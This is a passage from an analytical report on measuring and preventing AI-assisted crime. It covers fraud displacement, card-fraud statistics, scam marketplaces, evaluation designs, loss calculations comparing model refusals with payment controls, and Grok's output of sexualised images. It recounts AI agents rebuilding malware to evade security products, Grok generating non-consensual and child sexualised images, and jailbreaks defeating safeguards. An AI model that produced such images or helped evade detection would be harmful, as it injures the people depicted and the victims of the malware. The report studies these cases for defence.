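
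A poorly chosen comparison group can distort the result more than chance does. Suppose 40 of the 440 frauds at the comparison banks were committed by offenders who left the first bank because of the holds. Without the holds, fraud would then not have grown at all. The holds removed 80 invoice frauds, but offenders committed 30 gift-card frauds and 40 frauds at the other banks instead, so the true net reduction is 10. The formula still gives 80, because it counts the displaced crimes as part of a general rise.

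### What 102 evaluations found

The best-known evidence on displacement comes from Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, who reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. Many of these looked for several kinds of displacement, which gave some 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of them and diffusion in 27 per cent. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the two effects, displacement was on average smaller than the gain. Guerette's guide breaks the observations down by type:

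| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The two totals, which criminologists often cite as evidence that diffusion is as likely as displacement, are similar only because spatial diffusion was so common. In the other four types together, displacement appeared in 28 per cent of observations and diffusion in 17 per cent. Those types matter more for AI-assisted crime, because an offender can change the method or the target without changing location. Tactical displacement is among the least studied types.

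The review started from more than 200 evaluations, about half of which had not examined displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" either effect, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak to establish whether either occurred. The review is good evidence that blocked crime does not always move, but poor evidence of how much moves in any particular case.

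### Why online crime may move more easily

Most explanations for limited displacement concern physical effort. Guerette argues that crime that moves usually stays close by because offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know, and unfamiliar places carry extra risk. Online, a bank in another city takes no longer to reach than one in the next street. An AI model can also reduce the effort of learning a new method, such as by drafting the first messages of a scam the offender has never tried. Guerette also expects casual offenders to move less readily than career criminals and people who offend for money, a description that fits organised fraudsters well.

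The older results may also understate displacement to the internet. Guerette notes that police data can miss offenders who switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

Some of the reasoning carries over to online crime, because fraudsters also have habits and may lack the accounts or contacts that a new method needs. When Swedish banks tightened identification for cheques, evaluators found no sign that the fraud had moved to other likely crimes. Researchers therefore have to check case by case how easily online crime moves, and payment cards offer the longest record.

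### Chip cards and the growth of online shopping

A chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the data on a card's magnetic stripe cannot use the copy at a chip terminal. The chip does nothing when a thief types a stolen card number into a website. If offenders moved, counterfeit fraud should have fallen and remote fraud (online, by telephone or by post) should have risen. British industry figures, from Electronic Payments International for 2008, Finextra's *UK card fraud losses fall to 11-year low* for 2011 and UK Finance for later years, fit this only in part:

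| Year | Counterfeit-card losses | Remote losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m |
| 2011 | £36.1m | £220.9m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m |

Britain adopted chip cards in the mid-2000s, yet counterfeit losses were still rising in 2008. Criminals were copying the magnetic stripes of British cards and using the copies in countries without chips, an example of spatial displacement. This displacement shrank as those countries adopted chips.

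Remote losses rose by 243 per cent between 2001 and 2008, but The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* reports that online shopping grew by 524 per cent, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote losses per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45 per cent, though this figure is rough because the losses include telephone and postal orders. The growth in shopping could account for the whole rise in losses, although the rate might have fallen further if chips had not blocked counterfeiting. Remote losses then fell by 18.9 per cent in 2009, which the industry attributed to better detection and customer authentication, so any fraud that had moved online could still be reduced there.

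The United States adopted chip cards later, mainly from 2015. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) gives official figures showing that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Even if all of the fall in in-person fraud had shifted to remote fraud, about $400 million of the rise would need another explanation. More shopping cannot fully explain the rise either, because the rate of remote fraud per dollar spent also rose significantly (Federal Reserve, 2018). Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions.

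A longer series of debit card data gives weaker evidence of displacement. Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City calculated fraud rates on networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Remote debit payments on these networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021, so losses would have grown fivefold at a constant fraud rate, even without displacement. The remote fraud rate rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before most shops used chips. It rose by less than $2 over the next two years.

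One reason may be that American offenders had little need to move. Counterfeit fraud on these networks cost $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person payments in 2015 and $9.10 in 2021, according to Kansas City Fed data. Some offenders damaged the chip on a counterfeit card so that the terminal would read the stripe instead, much as French thieves had done by stamping on theirs. Hayashi notes that the remote fraud rate did rise significantly in many countries right after they adopted chips in the 2000s. Some fraud evidently moved online in those countries, but comparing total losses would exaggerate how much.

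British transfer scams may be changing in a similar way. Scams that redirect a payment meant for somebody genuine, such as invoice fraud, made up over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, according to UK Finance. Scams in which the victim pays the intended person, such as a fake investment adviser, have taken their place. The payee-name check hinders redirection far more than fake investments, so tactical displacement is plausible. But total APP losses grew by £156 million over those years, and a shift from one kind of scam to another cannot explain that growth.

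### Closing Huione Guarantee

Huione Guarantee was a marketplace on the messaging app Telegram where scammers bought money laundering and other services. It had handled about $27 billion by the time Telegram shut it down in May 2025. Merchants moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, whose user numbers quickly doubled, according to Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions*. Huione had already bought 30 per cent of Tudou in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026).

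Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, provides the best indication of volumes. Crypto News Australia's *Dark Markets Shift to Tudou After $27B Huione Shutdown, Elliptic Finds* describes Elliptic's June 2025 analysis, in which Tudou took on users and transactions at a pace that mirrored activity before the closure. That suggests almost complete displacement within weeks. The dollar totals cannot confirm this, because Huione's $27 billion and Tudou's $12 billion are lifetime figures. A proper test would need combined weekly volumes for all the rival markets, starting well before May 2025.

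Tudou stopped trading in its public Telegram groups in January 2026, after what Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* describes as sweeping American and British sanctions. Three more platforms then divided up its business, according to *The Tudou Succession*, by the security company Flare. Another rival, Xinbi, had recovered from Telegram's action against it and grown. Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that a similar number of markets were still operating and that Telegram had stopped acting against them.

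This is a much clearer case of displacement than chip cards, but it provides little evidence about whether launderers can be replaced. Telegram closed the place where they met their customers, and Huione's payment business kept operating. The launderers presumably kept their wallets and bank accounts and needed only a new group to advertise them in. Closing all the markets at once would have been a better test of whether the meeting place is a bottleneck.

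### Does AI make offenders adapt faster?

A Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The malware included two families of Windows programs and a tool that stole passwords saved in browsers. Once a new version went undetected, the operation put it on disposable servers for use against victims. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade detection faster than defenders can update it.

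This is tactical displacement with little human labour. Anthropic did not publish how long each cycle took or how many there were, so the gain over a skilled programmer is unknown. The operation was also run by spies, who don't need to cash out.

A fraudster who needs bank accounts may not achieve the same speed. If a facilitator lasts L days before somebody blocks it and takes R days to replace, the offender can use it for L/(L + R) of the time. Suppose a piece of malware lasts one day. The offender has working malware 12.5 per cent of the time if a programmer needs a week to rebuild it, and 96 per cent of the time if an agent needs an hour. Suppose a mule account also lasts one day but takes ten days to replace. If AI saves two of those ten days by drafting the job advertisement and persuading the recruit, the share of time with a working account rises only from 9 to 11 per cent.

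The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect such a difference. An agent can test new code at once and loses almost nothing if an attempt fails. Opening a bank account requires the bank's agreement and usually a real person's documents, and the gang may not learn that the account has failed until the bank freezes the money in it. A gang can shorten the gap by keeping spare accounts, and convincing fake faces could shorten it further. Evaluators should therefore record how long offenders take to replace what a measure removes, and repeat the measurement as AI tools improve.

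### Designs that suit this field

An interrupted time series needs only regular counts from long before and after a measure begins. The evaluator fits a line such as

Yₜ = a + bt + cSₜ + d(t − T)Sₜ

where Yₜ is the number of crimes in week t, T is the week the measure starts, and Sₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The term c is the immediate change, and d shows whether the effect grows or fades. If c is −20 and d is +2, the measure prevents 20 crimes in its first week and none by the eleventh. This matters because effects can be brief, as with the booter takedowns, whose effect was gone within about six weeks. The design is weak when something else happens at the same moment, so it helps to track a second series that the measure should not affect.

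Introducing a measure in stages provides a comparison group. A regulator could have a dozen banks adopt payment holds three at a time, in random order, and use the banks still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the holds. Britain's refund rule didn't allow this comparison because it took effect at every firm on the same day. Fraudsters could move to the banks still waiting, which would make the holds look more effective than they are. The evaluator can check for this by seeing whether fraud at those banks jumps each time another group adopts the holds.

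Randomised trials suit warnings and short delays, because a bank can assign these to individual payments at random. The trial has to concentrate on risky payments, because the rarer scams are, the more payments it needs. If 2 per cent of payments would otherwise be scams and a delay halves that share, the bank needs about 2,300 payments in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If only one in 10,000 would otherwise be a scam, it needs about 470,000 in each group. A bank with too few staff to telephone every customer at risk can also test calls by choosing at random whom to telephone, without withholding help that it could have given.

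Even a trial can miss displacement. A scammer whose victim's transfer is delayed may ask for gift cards instead, so the bank should ask customers some weeks later about losses through any payment method. The scammer may also target another customer in the group without delays. One way to detect this is to delay a tenth of risky payments in some regions and nine-tenths in others. If customers without delays lose more in regions where delays are common, the fraud is moving to them.

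An AI provider could likewise assign a stricter classifier to accounts at random, but it would see only whether people stopped asking. To learn whether fewer crimes followed, it would need to match the accounts to data from banks or victims, and sharing such data raises privacy problems.

### Measures that mislead

Companies and police tend to report what they did, since that is what they can count. Each of these figures can rise while crime stays the same or grows:

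| Figure | How it misleads | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | Rises when offenders open more accounts, and banned customers can return within days | Time until the offender is active again; price of a working account |
| Requests refused | Ten rewordings by one person count as ten refusals, and some of the people refused are honest | Whether the offender obtained the output by another route |
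| Takedowns made | Sites can return within hours under new names | Weekly attacks or victims across all sites |
| Reported losses | Depend on who reports and when | Number of victims; date of payment |

Total losses also don't measure how many people a crime affects. British card fraud losses in 2025 were 11 per cent below their 2018 peak, but the number of cases was 44 per cent higher. UK Finance attributes the smaller average loss partly to stronger authentication, which limits what a thief can take each time. Far more cardholders had to report a fraud and replace a card, even though a bank could fairly call the smaller losses a success.

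Figures for fraud prevented can overstate success because they grow with the number of attempts. Suppose a thief with a stolen card tries to make the same £500 purchase at four shops in turn, and only the last payment succeeds. A bank that counts every attempt would report £1,500 prevented and £500 lost, a prevention rate of 75 per cent, even though the thief completed the purchase.

An evaluator can also mislead by counting crime only in the places a measure protects. ABA Banking Journal's *Visa* (2018) reported Visa's announcement that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 76 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2017 at American shops that had installed chip terminals. At that point 37 per cent of storefronts still did not accept chip cards, and a thief with a counterfeit card could still use it there.

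## Choosing between steps: a worked calculation

A bank or an AI company has to choose a measure before anyone can evaluate what the measure achieved. A short calculation can help. Several of the inputs are usually guesses, so the total is unreliable, but the calculation shows which guess the choice depends on.

### Writing down the loss

The expected yearly loss from a crime is

L = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × h

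N is the number of attempts. Each p is the chance that an attempt gets through one scene of the script, given that it got through the earlier ones, and h is the average loss from a success. Suppose fraudsters send 50,000 false invoices a year. Half reach someone who can pay them, 2 per cent of those people pay, and in 80 per cent of those cases the fraudsters get the money out before a bank freezes it. That makes 400 successful frauds a year and, at $25,000 each, a loss of $10 million.

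Halving any one of these chances halves the loss, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one scene to another. What matters is how far a real measure can lower the chance. Coverage (c) is the share of offenders who have to pass the point where the measure operates. The block rate (b) is the share of their attempts that it stops. Rerouting (r) is the share of those blocked attempts that succeed some other way, such as through a different model or bank. The measure then prevents this share of the loss:

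s = c × b × (1 − r)

The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | Coverage | Block rate | Rerouting | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| Payment control | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40% | 21.6% |

Refusals prevent less of the loss than the payment control here, even though they stop a larger share of the attempts they cover. A model that refused every fraudulent request would prevent only 10 per cent of the loss, because most offenders would get the same text elsewhere. Refusals would match the payment control only if rerouting fell from 80 to 28 per cent. With both measures in place, 94 per cent of the loss gets past the refusals and 78.4 per cent of that gets past the payment control, so together they prevent about 26 per cent.

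### The uplift ceiling

These figures overstate what refusals achieve because they assume that an offender who finds no other model gives up, when a fraudster could still write an invoice by hand. Suppose AI triples what a fraudster steals, so that one who carries on without it still takes a third as much. A refusal then prevents at most two-thirds of that fraudster's thefts, and the refusals in the example prevent 4 per cent of the loss instead of 6. Even if no fraudster switched to another model, refusals would prevent 20 per cent of the loss. The payment control, which is not subject to the two-thirds limit, would still prevent more.

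More generally, if AI multiplies an offender's takings by *m*, refusals can remove at most 1 − 1/*m* of them. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a small survey of security experts and forecasters about programs that spread by themselves and damage data. In their median estimate, yearly damage would rise two- to fivefold if AI that let moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits became widely available. This suggests that the most refusals could prevent is between half and four-fifths of that damage.

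The result also depends on which offenders the refusals don't cover. The example assumes that the uncovered half use models that never refuse, so they steal as much as the others. If they used no AI, the covered half would account for three-quarters of the loss, and refusals would prevent 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.2 × ⅔, or 6 per cent. With no rerouting, refusals would prevent 30 per cent, more than the payment control. An analyst should therefore measure coverage as a share of the loss when offenders differ in how much they steal.

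Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, express the same ceiling in time. They define uplift as the risk with a safeguarded model available, minus the risk if nobody had the model. The developer hires testers to get a set of harmful requests answered and records how long they take to evade the safeguards. The developer adds this to the time a novice would need with an unguarded model, then compares the total with how long novices are willing to spend. If a project takes 30 days without AI and 10 with an unguarded model, an offender saves no time by using the model if evasion takes more than 20 days.

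This is more realistic than a fixed block rate because it accounts for patient offenders getting through while others give up. The same calculation can include blocks outside the AI model, since they lower the chance of success or the damage whether or not the offender has AI. However, Clymer and colleagues designed the method for cases where novices attempt large-scale harm, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

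### An offender who cannot do without AI

Now suppose the offender has no technical skill and wants an AI agent to break into company networks. Few models are good enough, so coverage is 0.9. The block rate is 0.6, as before, but only 30 per cent of blocked attempts succeed with another model. Refusals prevent 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8 per cent of the loss. The ceiling does not reduce this figure, because the offender can steal nothing without AI.

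Refusals prevent more because they cover more offenders, who also have fewer substitutes. The model is no better at recognising a harmful request than it was in the invoice example. A capable open-weight model could quickly erase that advantage. If it pushed rerouting above 60 per cent, refusals would prevent less than the payment control's 21.6 per cent, even with the same coverage.

### Which inputs have evidence

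Coverage is easiest to observe for payments. In Fortra's records of business email compromise, fraudsters asked for a wire transfer in only 16 per cent of cases. A hold on wire transfers would therefore have a coverage of 0.16 instead of 0.9 and, with the other inputs unchanged, would prevent just under 4 per cent of the frauds. It would protect a larger share of the money, because wire requests are for large sums.

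For refusals, coverage is mostly a guess. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that powerful downloadable models are implicated in many misuse incidents. This suggests that coverage is well below 1, but "many" is too vague to give a value for the formula.

Measured block rates for refusals vary enormously by crime. Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian offender, whereas three commercial filters detected none of 250 romance-baiting dialogues. For payments, evaluators usually measure the final result rather than the separate inputs. British transfer scams fell by about 21 per cent after the refund rule, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts the banks blocked or how many of the blocked attempts succeeded elsewhere.

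Uplift has been harder to measure than many accounts of AI crime imply. In the week-long chat trial, volunteers complied with the AI about two and a half times as often as with a person. Taken at face value, that means refusals could cut compliance by at most 60 per cent, but the trial was small and involved no money.

Rerouting has the weakest evidence. In the review of 102 evaluations, evaluators saw some displacement 26 per cent of the time. That figure can't be used for *r* because it doesn't measure the share of blocked crimes that moved.

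An analyst can often choose without knowing *r* by calculating the value at which the better choice changes and judging whether it is plausible. In the invoice example, refusals are the better choice only if rerouting is below 28 per cent, even before the uplift ceiling is applied. Most fraudsters can find another model to write a payment reminder, so the payment control is better under any reasonable guess. For the unskilled intruder, the threshold is 60 per cent, and rerouting below that level is much harder to rule out, so it would be worth paying someone to test what open-weight models can do.

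### Honest users, delay and who must act

The loss formula leaves out the cost to honest users, so the analyst has to add it. Suppose the payment control in the invoice example delays 200,000 honest payments a year at a cost of $5 each, or $1 million, and the refusals turn away 50,000 honest requests at $2 each, or $100,000. The payment control prevents $2.16 million of fraud and the refusals prevent $400,000, so the payment control has the larger net benefit. But the refusals prevent $4 of fraud for each dollar of cost to honest users, compared with $2.16 for the payment control.

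A fair comparison holds the burden equal. The bank could delay only the riskiest tenth of those payments, which would cut the burden to $100,000. If this still prevented a third as much fraud as delaying all of them, it would prevent $720,000, compared with $400,000 for refusals at the same burden. Whether delays prevent more fraud than refusals therefore depends on how well the bank can rank payments by risk, which it can test on its own records.

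The time each measure takes to introduce can also change the ranking. An AI company can change its own model without waiting for anyone, whereas a payment control may need new rules and work at every bank. If the payment control takes two years to introduce, it prevents $2.16 million in losses over three years, against $1.2 million for refusals that start at once. Refusals prevent more over that period if the delay exceeds about 29 months. They can also prevent some losses while the banks prepare.

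A measure that starts quickly can also fail quickly. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their illustrative settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within one month would act in time. They warn that this result doesn't hold for harms an offender can cause in a few days. Some ShinyHunters intrusions took only hours.

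A single company can introduce refusals, but a payment control is weak until most banks have it. If half the banks adopt it, coverage falls to 0.45, and rerouting might rise to 80 per cent as gangs open mule accounts at the others. The control would then prevent 3.6 per cent of the loss, slightly less than refusals do. A regulator that can require every bank to adopt the control therefore has a better option than any single bank does.

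### Adding scores and costing attacks

Several organisations have published methods for scoring AI-assisted attacks, and each measures something different. Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts adds up points for the offender, the model's contribution and the damage. Guru and colleagues chose not to multiply these because a single zero would make the whole score zero. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool might produce an exploit that can spread by itself. Because the user has no harmful intent, a multiplied score would be zero, although the company would certainly want to know about the exploit. An offender who has built working malware but has no known victim would also score zero.

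Adding the components keeps such cases visible, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is reasonable for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it would mislead somebody choosing where to block a crime. Suppose three components count equally and a bank makes it impossible to collect the money. The loss falls to zero, but the summed score falls by no more than a third of its maximum.

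Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look at attackers' costs. They chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and denial of service, based on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and Google's records of other incidents. They compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation. As AI improves, analysts would re-estimate the cost of the same attacks by testing new models on the phases that cost attackers most. The published results, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now only of historical interest, but the method can be repeated with any model.

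Suppose one phase takes 36 per cent of an attacker's resources. If AI halved the cost of that phase, the whole attack would become 18 per cent cheaper. A refusal that forced the attacker to work unaided would then raise the cost of the attack by 22 per cent from its new level. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging defences by the costs they impose on attackers, which would allow a refusal to be compared with a software update. But this doesn't measure how much victims lose. An 18 per cent saving could lead to many more attacks if attacks were previously just short of profitable, or to no more if attackers lack something else, such as a way to collect the money.

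### Multiplying the steps

Work by the research organisation SaferAI comes closest to the loss formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its general approach of mapping how a hazard leads to harm and then quantifying that path. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. To get the chance of success, they multiply the chances of succeeding at each step, using steps from MITRE ATT&CK and leaving out any whose failure would not stop the attack.

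Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against a small company. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model that played five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they had both kinds of estimate, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones did, in places by more than a factor of ten. With late-2025 AI, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

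Defenders can still use the models to decide where to look. In the small-company scenario, attackers without AI failed more often at gaining higher privileges than at moving between machines. With late-2025 AI, they failed more often at moving between machines. A defender who ranks the steps only once may therefore protect the wrong one.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They mention that another factor could be added for the chance of getting past safeguards, but leave it out because determined attackers could already jailbreak the leading models. Their estimates therefore give the uplift ceiling, which is the harm AI could add if refusals stopped nobody. An analyst would still need coverage, block rate and rerouting to work out how much of that harm refusals remove.

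Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, account for access by multiplying the harm from a model by a number. This number is 1 when anybody can use the model through the developer's service, lower when only vetted customers can, and possibly higher when anyone can download it. By their central estimate, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5 per cent of the public level.

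That is far beyond anything in the invoice example, but the access numbers are the researchers' own guesses. They start from $500 billion of cybercrime a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders, yet about 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they judge defenders' AI to be most mature. If defenders' AI offset three-quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

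All these products need a separate estimate of the number of attempts. A reader commenting on SaferAI's post objected that the number of attacks may rise sharply when an attack pays well, and suspected that experts would do better to estimate the total damage directly. A measure that lowers the payoff may likewise reduce the number of attempts. In the invoice example, the average attempt brings in $200, and the payment control cuts this to about $157. If each attempt costs the gang $160, the crime no longer pays, and the control could prevent nearly all of it rather than just 21.6 per cent. Asking experts for a total might capture this effect, but a bank couldn't tell from the total alone which step to block.

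### When steps fail together

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the right overall rate only if each chance is measured among attempts that got through the earlier steps. Suppose half of all offenders are experts who get through each of five steps 90 per cent of the time, and half are beginners who manage 10 per cent. An analyst who tested both groups on every step separately would find an average success rate of 50 per cent each time, and would expect 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, of attempts to succeed. But 59 per cent of the experts' attempts would succeed and practically none of the beginners', so the overall rate would be about 30 per cent, nearly ten times the estimate.

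The formula gives the right answer if the analyst uses the chance of passing each scene among those who reached it. Those chances are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. The later ones are high because nearly everyone left after the first two scenes is an expert. Murray and colleagues accordingly asked the experts they consulted to assume that the attacker had got through the previous step. However, SaferAI acknowledges in its post that the models still combine the estimates as if the risk factors were independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find the same weakness in some common models of cyber risk. They recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which chances depend on which, but note that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

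The same mistake can make a measure look far better than it is. In the example, a refusal that stopped every beginner would block half of all attempts but prevent almost no loss. This could happen with real refusals, since *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* found that low-skill offenders got little out of AI coding tools. Some of the people refusals stop would have failed at a later step anyway.

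Alternative routes cause an error in the other direction. Suppose an intruder tries both phishing, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a software flaw, which has a 20 per cent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44 per cent. A measure that halves the success of phishing lowers this to 32 per cent, a fall of about a quarter rather than half. Anterola and colleagues warn that a model that includes only one route in the product will understate the offender's chance of success. Murray and colleagues separately treat the case where an attacker has time for only one route.

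Measures can overlap as well. The figure of 26 per cent for refusals and the payment control together is calculated as if each stopped frauds independently of the other. The total would stay at 21.6 per cent if the payment control would have caught every fraud that the refusals prevent, and would rise to 27.6 per cent if the two never caught the same fraud. This range is narrow because the refusals prevent so little, but two strong measures could overlap much more. An analyst can reduce all of these errors by running the calculation separately for each kind of offender and adding up the losses.

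## Harms that need no cash-out

The fraud scripts include a payment that a bank can try to stop. Someone who makes a fake nude of a classmate or wants to start an epidemic may not be after money. Without a payment to block, an analyst has to work with the remaining scenes, and much of the harm may already have happened by the time anyone can intervene in the later ones.

### Sexual images on X

Making and posting a sexual image of a real person without their consent used to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The offender obtained a suitable tool, found a photograph of the target, generated the image in private and posted it somewhere public. In December 2025 xAI, which develops Grok and shares an owner with the social network X, let people edit images on X itself. A user could then complete all four steps with one public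 reply to somebody's photograph telling Grok to change the clothes, and Grok posted the result in the same thread.

The change also removed most of the points where another company could have intervened. X could still take an image down afterwards, but its record was poor. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which reports of non-consensual sexual images on X led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly. X also blocks known images by their digital fingerprints, but this cannot stop a new image the first time it is posted.

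*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that simple requests were enough to get sexualised images from Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in under two weeks, including 23,338 that probably showed children. According to The Decoder, the centre used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images, then scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok had made. The figure for children rests on 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all 3 million as non-consensual, but the centre counted sexualised images whether or not the people in them had consented.

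X restricted Grok in two stages. On 9 January it limited image-making to paying subscribers. Verified users had made 22 per cent of the images until then, so the paywall could have cut the total by 78 per cent if no unverified users had subscribed to keep making them. But Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images for free. In mid-January X announced that it had also stopped the Grok account on X from making intimate images of real people for any user, including subscribers. The table shows what researchers found before and after.

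| Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) | 53% |
| 29 December–9 January | Sexualised images (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | 65% |
| 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing (AI Forensics) | Under 10% |
| 19 February–27 March | Image conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it (Fontana and colleagues) | 3% |

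Only the two figures from AI Forensics use the same measure, so the table does not show a fall from 65 to 3 per cent. The drop from 53 to under 10 per cent is large, but it came just after the paywall, which may have changed who was making requests as well as what Grok would do. Grok's own website was still producing far more explicit images at the time.

Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations. In 57 of them, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Another 1,436 conversations contained images the researchers could no longer retrieve, perhaps because X had removed some of them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the abusive share would have been just under 6 per cent. Abuse had therefore become a small part of Grok's output, though it continued throughout the five weeks. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting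 Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that researchers thought the new filters had reduced "undress" images of real people. Users were complaining about the filters on forums, which suggests the alternatives were less convenient.

Refusing these requests burdens honest users much less than refusing requests for payment reminders, where a classifier might stop more than 100 honest requests for each fraudulent one. Fontana and colleagues had an open-weight model flag suspicious conversations, which a person then checked. Of the 2,643 conversations the model flagged, 1,117 did not meet the definition. If X had used the same model to block images before Grok posted them, it would have stopped about three non-abusive images for every four abusive ones. That would have been 2.3 per cent of all non-abusive image conversations. Some of the mistakes were borderline,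 since human reviewers disagreed about what counted as intimate.

A filter would have to examine the pictures as well as the words, because many individual edits would look harmless without the photograph. Three-quarters of the abusive conversations combined at least two kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. Account bans could also help, since nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases and 170 repeat requesters for more than half. But most of the 839 users involved appeared only once, so a provider that waited for repeat requests would miss them.

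### Cutting off the services behind the images

On X, one owner controlled nearly everything the offender needed. Elsewhere, what the offender needs is spread across websites that share image models, commercial "nudify" services that make people in photographs appear naked, and forums where users exchange tools and advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* separates harms that a public tool makes possible immediately, as Grok did, from harms that take skilled adaptation. The distinction matters because a service's refusal stops a casual user from making an image, while a skilled user can switch to a model on their own computer.

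The offender may not need to collect money, but the services usually do. Civitai, one of the largest websites for sharing image models, sold users credits. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 models there labelled "celebrity", downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Users could also pay others for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests and found that 323 were for deepfakes of real people. Some were for explicit deepfakes, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

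Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A payment control can therefore affect this crime through the supplier, even though the person who makes the image never cashes out.

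The ban made the models harder to find, but it didn't remove copies users had already downloaded. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 per cent of the 33,804 models of real people that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had found on Civitai. The rest may have moved to less visible places or stayed on users' computers.

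*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such movement in 282,154 posts from a community on the message board 4chan. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025. The data begin in June, after the ban, so nobody can tell whether the rise was unusual. One member complained of having to make private replacements and being unable to find models of two celebrities, which is a sign of friction as well as displacement.

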